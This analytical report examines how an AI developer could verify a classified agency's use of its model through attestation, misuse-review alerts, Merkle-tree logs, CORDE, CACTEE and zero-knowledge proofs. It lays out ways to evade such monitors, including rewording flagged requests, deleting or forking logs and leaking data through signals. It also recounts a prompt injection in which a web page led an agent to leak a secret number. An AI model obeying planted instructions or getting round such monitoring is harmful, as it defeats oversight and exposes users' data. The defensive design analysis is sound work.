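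The agency could choose to send the developer the audit record, which would contain no prompts. The record would show the dates on which the approved image received the key, but very little about how the model was used. A server that started in January and ran without a restart until the end of June would leave one key release on record, whether it had answered ten requests or all 6,291,456.

The blueprint does not include the report the developer would need to learn how the model is used. NVIDIA lets the data owner decide what the system may log and keep, and it keeps operational logs away from the model provider. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says that recording of prompts and responses should be off by default. It lets the developer decide which other events the software in the image produces, and lets the platform operator decide whether to collect them.

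The developer could design the image to produce a report, such as a monthly usage total, signed with a key that exists only inside the virtual machine. The agency could read the report, but altering it would invalidate the signature. The agency could still decline to collect the report or refuse to let it leave the network. The developer would notice that a report was missing but would not know why.

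A usage report also conflicts with one of Anthropic's own design principles. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the data owner be able to audit the software that processes its data and confirm that it does not save, copy or log the data in a way that allows later access. They had in mind customers who worry about what an AI company does with their data. A customer with a classified system has the same worry, and would want to examine any reporting code to make sure that a monthly total could not contain hidden data, such as a few words of a prompt encoded in its last digits.

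### Linking a tested model to the one in service

Key release shows that the approved software is running, but someone still has to check that it deserved approval. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link a test result to the model that people later use. The method lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the test questions to its owner.

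The method has three stages. In an optional first stage, a TEE makes a compressed copy of the model, stored with less numerical precision so that it needs less memory, and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. In the audit, the owner sends the encrypted model into a TEE and the auditor sends in encrypted test code and test data. The TEE runs the test and releases only one overall result, R, with a signed statement that can be written as

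A(M, AC, AD → R),

where M is the hash of the model, AC of the audit code and AD of the audit data. The statement goes into a public log. In the last stage, when the model enters service, a TEE fetches the statement, computes the hash of the model it has received and stops if the two hashes differ. It then signs each response together with the prompt, the model's hash and R, so the user has proof that an audited model produced it.

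Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service without graphics chips, and ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They sent it 500 prompts each from tests of general knowledge, summarization and toxic chat, and compared it with an uncompressed copy on an ordinary graphics chip.

| | Compressed model in enclave | Uncompressed model on graphics chip |
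| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality score | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The prototype works, but it is far too slow for heavy use. If responses on the invented cluster averaged 500 tokens, the agency would need about 110 of these enclaves to keep up. The paper's introduction gives an overhead of 21.7 times relative to a graphics chip, but that figure matches its results for ordinary processors without an enclave. The enclave's overhead is about 48 times. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics chips with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to perhaps 5 times. NVIDIA's later tests suggest that the protection now adds much less overhead than that, although they did not include an audit.

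The compressed model did noticeably worse than the full model on two of the three tests, though Schnabl and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences in how much text each setup could handle. If compression can change test scores this much, an audit of the compressed copy is only rough evidence about the full model.

The method fits an air gap fairly well, because the audit can take place before delivery on unclassified machines. Only the last stage has to run on the cluster, where the virtual machine checks the model's hash against a statement the agency has carried in. Schnabl and colleagues say the method also works for other AI systems, so a developer could use it to audit the classifier that screens prompts and record how many forbidden requests it caught. The agency could supply the test prompts without showing them to the developer. If those prompts were classified, the test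 would have to run on a classified machine, and the agency would have to clear the score for release.

The method starts each user session in a fresh enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage, so that nothing from one user's prompts reaches another. This privacy protection would hinder monitoring, because software that keeps no record of past sessions can't add up requests across them to detect mass surveillance.

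### What vendors offer now

Most of the components are commercially available. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* names more than a dozen partners for its Kubernetes design, including Red Hat, Dell and Fortanix. Some developers also sell confidential inference, but in Model Vault Encrypted, the product that Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes, the attestation evidence is for the customer.

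*Beyond Training* (September 2026), the broadest assessment, rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using evidence from four vendors. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already has in production. A rating of "currently deployable" means only that the underlying technology is in commercial use, and the survey assesses resistance to cheating separately. The author assigned the ratings alone. A second rater checked seven, agreeing on five and differing by one point on the other two.

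The survey's favorable ratings for resistance to cheating hold only if the organization running the model cooperates and the users have low to medium capabilities. The survey rates no mechanism as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A US intelligence agency with its own cluster has the resources of such a state, whether or not it intends to cheat.

The design can still be useful with a government customer, because many contract violations would be mistakes or the work of one office acting without its leaders' approval. An administrator might install last year's version, or a team in a hurry might turn off a safeguard that slowed it down. Key release would catch both, as long as neither the administrator nor the team could change the release policy. It gives much weaker evidence if an agency's leaders have decided to break the contract and hide the violation.

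### The three claims

If the key service follows the agreed policy and the hardware has not been compromised, encrypted delivery supports the first claim, that the agreed model is running. The developer's encrypted copy can run only inside the approved image. This gives stronger assurance than attestation does when the agency can already read the model's weights, because the agency can't simply start a second copy on an unmonitored server. It also can't retrain the model to remove its refusals, which *Beyond Training* identifies as a way to defeat safeguards that are part of the model.

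The second claim depends on where the safeguard is. If it sits inside the guest image, between the model and the only entry point for requests, the developer has good evidence that every prompt to the approved copy goes through it, because an image changed to bypass the safeguard would not receive the key. A safeguard in the agency's own gateway lacks this protection, because the gateway is outside the measured image and the agency can change it at any time. The agency's software can also break a forbidden task into innocuous requests before any of them reaches the safeguard.

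Key release cannot establish the third claim, that the customer uses the model only for permitted purposes, because attestation and key release both finish before the first prompt arrives. In NVIDIA's design, the customer then decides which users and programs may send requests. Software inside the image would have to read the prompts to tell permitted requests from forbidden ones.

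## Automated review that reports only an alert category

An automated reviewer is software that reads prompts and responses and raises an alert when it finds signs of misuse. It could run next to the customer's data and send the developer only a safety signal, which gives the alert's category and severity but none of the text. OpenAI previewed such a system, called Private Safety Processing, for commercial customers on August 19, 2026. The announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), left the technical details to a white paper promised for September.

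### Reviewing related interactions

Private Safety Processing builds on zero data retention, an option under which OpenAI keeps none of a business's prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI already ran automated checks for these customers, but only on each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for a cyberattack.

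To compare interactions, the software needs a stored record of earlier ones. Customers can keep that record on infrastructure they control. In August OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act.

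OpenAI's staff cannot open the content even after an alert, but a customer who appeals can choose to show them the relevant material. The one exception in the announcement is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, which cites Bloomberg. The rollout began in September, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

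Automated review can keep content from employees, but the reviewing software still has to unlock and read the data, wherever the customer stores them, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out. The customer's privacy therefore depends on what that software can send out, and a cautious customer would want proof of which software is running.

Attestation could supply that proof, but OpenAI's August announcement mentions neither attestation nor confidential computing. A separate OpenAI product, Private Inference, uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while the model runs, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). OpenAI began testing the product with a small group of customers in November.

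In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, proposes also using confidential computing and remote attestation for safety monitoring. Tetali argues that they can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data, but calls this an open area and lists appeals and software updates among the challenges. The talk does not show that Private Safety Processing already works this way.

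### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic first dealt with the same problem by requiring customers to let it keep their prompts and responses for 30 days. It introduced this requirement in June 2026 with the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each interaction and immediately discards it will miss the pattern.

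Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a case from one of Anthropic's threat reports. An operation against roughly 50 organizations used an AI agent that delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case is good evidence for keeping data for some time, but not for any particular number of days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic never argued that the retention period had to be 30 days.

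Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private test questions. Anthropic did not apply the rule to the latest version of Opus, another of its models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In an August risk report, the company still called the rule "essential" for its most capable models, but admitted it could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

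OpenAI previewed its alternative a week later. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a replacement for business customers, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no retention until the replacement was ready.

The replacement entered public beta on November 23. Businesses must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but they can keep them in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which performs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If the software finds something, Anthropic receives an alert but cannot open the related data.

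The customer receives what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. It contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Customers outside the business program were still under the June rule when Anthropic announced the change, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*.

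By November, the two companies had arrived at similar designs. Outsiders had little information to judge either design by when the companies announced them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* observed that neither company had published an independent audit or the specific criteria its software used to identify misuse.

### From a bank to an intelligence agency

OpenAI offers its system to eligible businesses. Neither its announcement nor the reports by Axios and The Next Web describe it running on a classified network, so applying the design to the hypothetical agency is an extrapolation. The automated reviewer reads the prompts, so it would have to run on the air-gapped cluster. It would send full alerts to the agency's security office. Once the agency had cleared the categories and severities for release, someone would carry them out to the developer.

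In the commercial products, the developer or a cloud company runs the model, so every request passes through machines the customer does not administer. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company also operates the safeguards, and the data stay within its environment. A classified region could copy this arrangement, with the cloud company as the intermediary between the developer and the agency. On the hypothetical cluster, the agency itself would run the model, the reviewer and the store of past prompts.

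The reviewer would also need different rules from Anthropic's system, which looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. An intelligence agency may lawfully write attack software, which could set off cyber alerts every day. To detect mass domestic surveillance, the reviewer would have to recognize when many unremarkable requests concern Americans, but the prompts may not contain that information.

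Commercial customers also have a motive to investigate that the agency may lack. A bank alerted to stolen credentials is the victim and wants to find the thief. Agency leaders would probably welcome an alert about an employee who was spying on a neighbor. But if the leaders had approved the surveillance themselves, they could use the full alert to see which requests the reviewer had caught, then have staff reword the next ones until the alerts stopped. Anthropic's help center describes a similar method, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through.

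### How much the signals reveal

The agency would want to know how much classified information the signals could carry. Suppose a signal has 32 possible values, for example eight categories at four levels of severity. It then carries at most

log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

The total depends on how often the agency releases a signal. The table gives the maximum for four arrangements, excluding what the developer could learn from the signals' timing.

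| What leaves the network | Maximum per month | Maximum over the six-month licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One signal for each of 1,048,576 requests | 655 kilobytes | 3.9 megabytes |
| One signal for each alert, with 1,000 alerts a month | 625 bytes | 3.75 kilobytes |
| One monthly count for each of the 32 values | 84 bytes | 504 bytes |
| One signal a month | 5 bits | 30 bits |

A five-bit signal can encode one letter of the alphabet. If the reviewer sent a signal for every request, a malicious version could leak more than a million letters of classified text a month, about the length of a long novel. If it sent one only for each of 1,000 alerts, it could still leak a long paragraph. A reviewer working as intended would reveal far less, because nearly all its signals would report that it had found nothing. But a security officer deciding what may leave a classified network has to consider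 what a faulty or malicious program could do.

Honest signals also reveal more as they accumulate. One medium-severity alert about cyberattacks reveals very little about an intelligence agency, but six months of alerts, sorted by category, would show which kinds of sensitive work the agency does and when each kind increases. The agency would therefore need to record every signal it releases, so that it could judge the next one together with all the earlier ones.

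When an alert arrives can reveal more than its label does. If the reviewer sends an alert as soon as it reads a request, the developer may be able to work out which of the month's requests caused it. Identifying one request among 1,048,576 takes 20 bits, four times as many as the label carries. The developer would not know what the request contained, but if several cyberattack alerts arrived on a Monday and a foreign power company lost its network that Wednesday, anyone who had seen the alerts could guess at a connection.

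The agency could remove most of this information by sending one message of fixed size on the same day every month, even if there were no alerts. This schedule would suit an air-gapped network, where people have to carry the messages anyway. But if a forbidden use began just after one report, the developer would not learn of it for about a month. The message could also carry very little detail. A single 5-bit signal could report the most serious category seen that month, but not whether the reviewer had raised one alert or a thousand.

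### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose 10 of the month's 1,048,576 requests violate the contract. The reviewer catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted requests. These rates are assumptions, since OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* also remarked on the lack of detail about how the system would handle false positives. The expected numbers of alerts are:

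- true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts: 1,048,566 × 0.001 ≈ 1,049

Only about one alert in 118 flags a real violation, even though the reviewer correctly passes 99.9 percent of permitted requests. Violations are so rare that wrongly flagging the other 0.1 percent produces far more alerts than the violations do. For half of the alerts to be real, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one permitted request in 117,000.

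The developer would receive 1,058 labels and could not read any of the requests behind them. The total would not help much either. If errors are independent, the number of false alerts in a month with no violations would typically vary by about 32 in either direction (the square root of 1,049), so the nine extra alerts would be too few to distinguish from normal variation. Real workloads change from month to month, so the actual variation would probably be larger.

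False alerts also weaken the OpenAI researcher's argument that a classifier does not have to be perfect to catch mass surveillance. A classifier with a 1 percent chance of flagging each of 1,000 forbidden requests would flag ten on average, but a developer who sees only each alert's category could not tell those ten from the thousand or so false alerts that arrive in the same month.

Reviewing linked interactions together could improve these odds a good deal, because the software makes fewer judgments. Suppose 1,024 people each send the model 1,024 requests a month, and the software judges each person's month as a whole. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would raise about one false alert a month. The rate would probably be higher, since a month of work contains more that the software could misread, but even at 1 percent there would be only about ten false alerts a month.

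An office could try to avoid detection by dividing the work among several accounts, which is why both companies emphasize patterns across accounts. It could also spread the work over a longer period than the reviewer examines. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not said how long its review window was, which makes it hard to estimate how much an attacker could hide this way.

### Who investigates

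Someone who can read the prompts has to separate the nine real alerts from the rest. At ten minutes each, 1,058 alerts would take about 176 hours a month, which is a manageable workload of roughly one full-time job. Reading every request would take about 110 full-time jobs. The remaining difficulty would be finding an investigator both sides trust.

In OpenAI's design, the customer decides what to share in an appeal. That works for a business that wants OpenAI to reverse a decision about its account. The agency has less reason to appeal, because the developer cannot shut down a model that runs on the agency's own servers. The agency could show the developer's cleared staff a few obviously harmless false alarms and withhold the nine real alerts. The developer would expect most alerts to go unexplained, because there would be more than a thousand a month.

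The developer would learn more if it could choose which alerts to examine. The agency could number the alerts and let the developer pick 50 at random every month. The developer's cleared staff would then read the prompts behind those 50 in the agency's building. In any month, they would have about a 35 percent chance of seeing at least one of the nine real alerts. If violations continued at the same rate, the chance would rise to about 93 percent over the six-month licence.

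The prompts alone might not settle the matter. An investigator who read a request to summarize someone's messages would need to know whether that person was an American and what legal authority the agency had for holding the messages, and might also need to see other requests from the same office. If the agency agreed to this, it would open part of its intelligence work to a supplier's employees, who would still need permission to tell their own company what they found. The agency could instead have its inspector general, an internal watchdog, investigate, but the developer would then have to trust a government official's verdict.

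The agency would also have to keep the evidence long enough. If it deleted prompts after 30 days and sent alerts monthly, the text behind an alert from the first day of the month would be gone at about the time the developer received the alert. The agency could avoid this by keeping flagged records longer. For comparison, Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

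### What attestation would add

The developer could use attestation to check that the agency had loaded the agreed reviewer with the agreed rules, and a signature on each signal to check that nobody had altered it. The agency's security staff could also inspect the reviewer's code, including the part that limits each signal to 32 possible values, and then use attestation to confirm that the same code was running.

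Attestation shows that the agreed reviewer ran but can't show that it judged correctly, so the developer and the agency would still have to test it beforehand. Inspection also creates a risk for the developer, since agency staff who have studied the reviewer's code will have a better idea of how to get around it.

The reviewer also can check only the records it receives. In the commercial version of OpenAI's design, the customer may store those records, but OpenAI handles each incoming request. On the cluster, the developer doesn't handle the requests. If the agency's administrators deleted a thousand prompts before a scan, the approved reviewer would examine the rest, find no violation and send a correctly signed signal reporting none.

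## Tamper-evident logs and proof that nothing was left out

A tamper-evident log would make it hard for the agency's administrators to delete prompts unnoticed before the automated reviewer scans them, because anyone who has a short fingerprint of the log can later detect a changed or deleted entry. Building such a log takes little more than a hash function. Establishing completeness, meaning that the log contains every event it is meant to record, is much harder because an unrecorded request leaves no trace to check.

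### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, the same construction that attestation uses for software components. The hash of each entry includes the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Suppose a log has eight entries, e₁ to e₈, and the developer keeps a copy of h₈. If an administrator rewrites e₃, h₃ and every later hash change, so h₈ no longer matches the developer's copy. Deleting e₃ or swapping it with e₄ has the same effect. But checking e₃ against h₈ also requires all the later entries, so an inspector who wanted to confirm one early entry in a log of a million would have to process nearly all the others.

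A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define the version for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to identify themselves. For eight entries, the log computes:

- eight leaf hashes, Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ eᵢ)
- four hashes of pairs, such as P₁₂ = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)
- two hashes that each cover four entries, Q₁₄ = H(1 ‖ P₁₂ ‖ P₃₄) and Q₅₈ = H(1 ‖ P₅₆ ‖ P₇₈)
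- one root, R = H(1 ‖ Q₁₄ ‖ Q₅₈).

The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log with root R. For e₃ it consists of L₄, P₁₂ and Q₅₈. The inspector hashes e₃ to get L₃, combines that with L₄ to get P₃₄, adds P₁₂ to get Q₁₄, and adds Q₅₈ to get R. If the result equals the root the inspector already holds, e₃ was the third entry in the log. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. A month of requests on the invented cluster, 1,048,576 or 2^20 entries, needs

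20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

A log of the full six months needs at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the entries of a shorter one. If the developer received the root when the log had four entries, that root was Q₁₄. Once the log has eight, the agency sends Q₅₈, and the developer checks that H(1 ‖ Q₁₄ ‖ Q₅₈) equals the new root. The proof needs more hashes if the older log ended partway through one of the tree's two main branches. For a log of n entries, Laurie and colleagues give a maximum of log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. For the six-month log that is 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

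Certificate Transparency also gives companies a reason to log the certificates they issue. Browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would make unlogged certificates useless. On the agency's cluster, an analyst could use the model's answer whether or not the request had been logged, so the software that runs the model would have to refuse unlogged requests.

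### Entries that someone could guess

Although a hash can't be reversed, someone who has a leaf hash can recover a short entry by hashing every possible value and seeing which one matches. If each entry is one of the 32 safety signals from the automated reviewer, this takes at most 32 guesses. Inclusion proofs reveal leaf hashes. The proof for e₃ contains L₄, so an inspector with permission to see e₃ could work out e₄ as well. Longer entries are also at risk if they follow a template. If every request reads "summarize the messages from" followed by a ten-digit phone number, there are only 10 billion possibilities, and one graphics chip can try them in seconds.

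The remedy is to add a secret random value, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it:

Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ sᵢ ‖ eᵢ).

With a 32-byte salt, guessing the entry no longer helps because the person would also have to guess the salt. The agency stores each salt next to its entry and gives both to an inspector when it discloses the entry. A month of salts takes up about 34 megabytes. The agency has to preserve them because it could not prove that an entry was genuine without its salt.

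### CORDE

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes CORDE, a system for companies that run AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling other software) on their customers' private data. An agent may have to send some of that data to an outside service such as a search engine. CORDE's software, which runs inside a TEE, lets the data out only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and a stated reason in a log that the user can read.

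In the researchers' demonstration, a user gave an agent a confidential reference number and told it not to share the number outside. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent sent it without telling the user in its reply. The log contained the outgoing request, including the number.

CORDE works as follows:

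1. Before sending any data, the user's software checks by attestation that the agreed program is running and finds out which log it writes to.
2. When the agent needs to send something out, the program first submits a record of it to a ledger, which runs in a separate TEE.
3. The ledger gives the record the next number in that user's sequence, makes it a permanent part of the log and confirms that it has done so.
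4. The program then sends the recorded data to the recorded recipient. If no confirmation arrives, it sends nothing.

Shiina and colleagues call this rule "commit before disclosure". A programming library helps enforce it by tracking everything the agent derives from a user's data, and an automated checker searches the agent's code for ways to bypass the log.

To read the log, the user sends a nonce. The ledger signs the nonce together with the user's identity and the latest sequence number, n. The user then checks for a signed record at every number from 1 to n, so a deleted record would leave a gap. The protocol also protects against rollback, in which an operator hides an entry by restoring a copy of the log made before it. The ledger keeps its current state inside the TEE, and an old signed answer would contain the wrong nonce.

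An operator could also keep two logs, write the disclosures to one and show users the other. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view defeats the audits in Certificate Transparency, and that people therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. CORDE gives each log a fixed identity. The ledger generates a key pair inside its TEE when it starts, and the private key never leaves. The user learns the public key in step 1 and later checks that the records carry signatures traceable to it. Records from a second log would fail this check.

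The researchers tested CORDE on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 seconds without it, an increase of 0.44 percent. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a log entry. When the researchers deliberately made the log fail, the corresponding requests did not go out. The agent completed only 13 percent of the tasks, but it did equally badly without CORDE.

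In a separate test, the ledger recorded about 877 entries a second. At that speed it could record a month of the invented agency's requests in about 20 minutes, so speed is unlikely to be a reason for leaving requests out.

These results hold only if the TEE hardware works as advertised and its makers are honest. Someone the users trust must also review the code, including the program that runs the model, which CORDE's checker does not examine. Shiina and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and similar side channels, and assume that the operator cannot copy or rewind the ledger while it is running. CORDE does not guarantee that the log will remain available. If enough of the ledger's machines crash at once, users permanently lose access to the old log.

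### When the customer runs the log

CORDE protects users from a company that runs the model for them. On the invented cluster, the customer runs the model and the developer wants to check the customer, which changes most of the design.

| | In CORDE | On the invented cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the model and the log | The service provider | The agency |
| Who checks the log | The user | The developer |
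| What the log records | Data that leave the TEE | Every request and response |
| What the checker may read | Every entry about the user's own data | None of the entries |
| What the checker can compare with the log | The user's own conversations | Nothing |
| What discourages concealment | The risk of losing users' trust | The contract, and perhaps an inspector or a court |

CORDE does not log the model's answer to the user, because an answer that goes only to the person who asked for it discloses nothing new. A usage log would have to include that answer. The rule would become "commit before answer", meaning the software would record the prompt and answer, wait for confirmation, and only then show the analyst the answer.

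Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider will avoid any attack that users could notice, because those users might leave. CORDE can therefore treat a missing log as an error and rely on the provider to prevent it. The most important difference here is that the agency has no comparable reason to avoid detection. If it told the developer that a crash had destroyed the log for March, the developer would know the log was missing but not whether the crash had happened, and the model would keep running on the agency's servers in the meantime.

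### A log that stays on the classified network

The agency could keep the full entries on its own disks and release only the log's signed root. With the encrypted delivery described earlier, the process could work like this:

1. The developer builds the logging software into the same guest image as the model and the safeguard, so the decryption key goes only to an image that keeps the log.
2. For each request, the software records a sequence number, the time, the user's account, the prompt, the response and the reviewer's score. It adds a salt and commits the entry before the analyst receives the response.
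3. The entries and salts stay on the classified network, alongside the audit logs that accreditation rules already require.
4. Once a month, the software signs the root, the number of entries and the log's identity. The agency sends these to the developer with a consistency proof.

The monthly message would be under a kilobyte. Once the developer has it, the agency cannot change, remove, reorder or backdate an entry without causing a mismatch.

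Suppose a newspaper reports two years later that the agency used the model in March to monitor Americans. An inspector general or a judge could order the agency to produce the March log, recompute the root from all the entries, and compare it with the one the developer has held since April. To check a single entry, the inspector would need only that entry, its salt and 20 hashes. If agency staff forged an innocent-looking log after the story appeared, its root would not match the developer's copy.

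The root does not prevent the agency from deleting entries. If staff deleted them, the root and the count would prove that 1,048,576 entries had existed but could not restore them. The contract would need to set a retention period and treat any entry the agency cannot open as a violation. The root also does not show whether an entry is true. If an analyst wrote that the subject of a request was a foreigner, an inspector could be sure that the analyst wrote it in March but would still have to check whether it was correct.

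The developer can't tell from the root what the model was used for. A month of summarizing foreign cargo lists and a month of tracking Americans would both produce 32 random-looking bytes. The number of entries is more revealing, because a sudden increase could coincide with a military operation. The agency could hide the number by adding dummy entries until every month's log had 2,097,152 entries, which would add one hash to an inclusion proof.

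A security officer might object even to 32 random-looking bytes, because encrypted text also looks random and a malicious logging program could send part of a secret in place of the root. The officer could catch this by recomputing the root on a separate machine. The program could still try different salts until the root began with bits of the secret, and a billion attempts would let it choose about 30 bits. Generating the salts on a machine the agency controls would prevent this.

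The two sides would not have to wait for a scandal before opening entries. The contract could require the inspector general to open 1,000 of them each month, at positions determined by a random number that the developer sends after receiving the root. The order is important because an agency that knew the positions in advance could keep forbidden requests out of them. If 1,000 of the month's requests were forbidden, the chance of opening at least one would be

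1 − (1 − 1,000/1,048,576)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61 percent.

If only ten were forbidden, the chance would be about 1 percent. To recognize a pattern, the inspector would also need authority to open the other entries from the same account.

In CORDE's demonstration, the provider also investigated the user's complaint by having a second AI agent read the saved conversation inside the TEE and write a report on what had gone wrong. The ledger recorded the report before the provider received it. The report identified the instruction on the web page and left out the secret number. An inspector could use a similar agent to explain an entry to the developer without revealing the prompt. However, the report omitted the number only because the model followed its instructions, so a classification officer would probably want a person to read every such report before it is released.

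### Use that never reaches the log

Sequence numbers reveal when an entry has been deleted, but they don't reveal a request that never reached the logging software, because it never received a number. The agency could bypass the log in several ways.

- It could start a second copy of the approved image, with its own log, and report only the first log's root. The developer could prevent this with a technique from CORDE, whose ledger releases the key to stored conversations only to programs that write to that ledger. The key service for the model's weights could apply the same condition.
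- It could copy the running log along with the model, send the forbidden requests to the copies, and then throw them away. The original log would have no gaps. CORDE assumes that operators cannot do this, but the agency would have the machines in its own building and as much time as it liked.
- It could use another company's model, which the developer's log would not cover.
- It could use the model only to prepare the work. An analyst might ask it for a program that matches names to location records, then run the program on ordinary computers for months. The log would contain one request for code.

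Encrypted delivery makes the first two harder by tying the model to software that keeps the log. The last two do not involve the developer's model at the moment of the violation, so no improvement to the model's log would record them.

As with key release, the log gives better evidence against a single office acting without its leaders' approval. The office would need the administrators' help to copy a server, and would leave a permanent record if it used the normal server.

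### Certificates that outlast the computation

Ordinary attestation requires the verifier to exchange messages with a running TEE, but an inspector who arrives two years later may find that the agency has switched off the server. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a system that produces certificates people can check after the computation has ended and the TEE no longer exists.

A controller program in a TEE creates a pair of keys and ties the public key to its attestation statement, much as Cohere's system does. It passes the data and an analysis program to a second TEE, which can include a graphics chip. That TEE runs the analysis without network access and returns the output with hashes of the program, inputs and results. The controller signs all of these with its private key to form a certificate. An inspector can later check the certificate by verifying the attestation statement,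 confirming that its public key matches the signature, and comparing the hashes with the expected ones.

Comparing log roots could reveal whether administrators had deleted a thousand prompts before an automated review. Suppose the approved reviewer processes the full March log, recomputes its root, and includes that root in the results. The developer would receive a certificate stating, for example, that the approved reviewer had examined a log with this root and flagged 1,058 entries. If the root matched the one from March, the developer would know that the reviewer had examined every entry in the original log and that the agency had not substituted an edited copy.

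Akkus and Rimac tested the system on datasets, models and software. Summarizing a table of text took less than three minutes, and running a benchmark on a model with 135 million parameters took just over an hour. Most certificates were between 14 and 130 kilobytes, but one reached about 178 megabytes because a certificate includes a hash for every file. The agency should therefore present a month's log as a single file rather than many small ones.

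CACTEE was designed for companies that want to prove something about a confidential dataset or model without showing it to anyone. Akkus and Rimac assume that the TEE is intact and leave physical attacks out of scope. They also assume that the data's owner does not collude with the operator of the service, but on the cluster the agency is both. CACTEE can also record where a computation took place, partly by timing messages to known points on the internet, which an air-gapped server cannot reach.

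A certificate may be weaker evidence if the agency holds it for years before releasing it. If someone extracted a chip's signing key in 2028, they could forge a certificate dated 2026. A certificate that the developer had already received in 2026 would still be good evidence, so the agency should release each one promptly instead of storing them for a future inspector.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

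A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Physicists have also adapted the idea for inspecting nuclear warheads. In principle, the agency could prove that its log obeyed a rule without revealing any entries, and the developer would not have to trust the agency's hardware. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that, of the common ways to verify a model's output, only cryptographic proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions alone. Even an agency that controlled every chip in the building could not produce a valid proof of a false statement unless it broke the cryptography or found a flaw in the proof system.

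The cost depends on the rule. Some rules involve only counting or comparing fields, such as a limit on the number of requests per account. Most of the work then lies in proving that the hidden entries really produce the published root. Solberg reports 2.8 microseconds for proving one step of a hash function called BLAKE3. If each entry on the invented cluster is 4 kilobytes long and takes about 70 steps to hash, a month's log would require

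1,048,576 × 70 × 2.8 microseconds ≈ 206 seconds.

This estimate covers only one part of the proof, and hiding the entries would take more computation because Sable is not zero-knowledge. Even at a hundred times this estimate, the proof would take less than six hours a month.

A ban on mass domestic surveillance is a different kind of rule because somebody has to interpret each request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists verifying the intent behind an AI agent's actions among five problems that no current technology or regulation solves. The agency could instead prove that the agreed reviewer had read every entry and raised no alert. The reviewer is likely to be a language model, so the agency would need a proof of inference, which shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular text.

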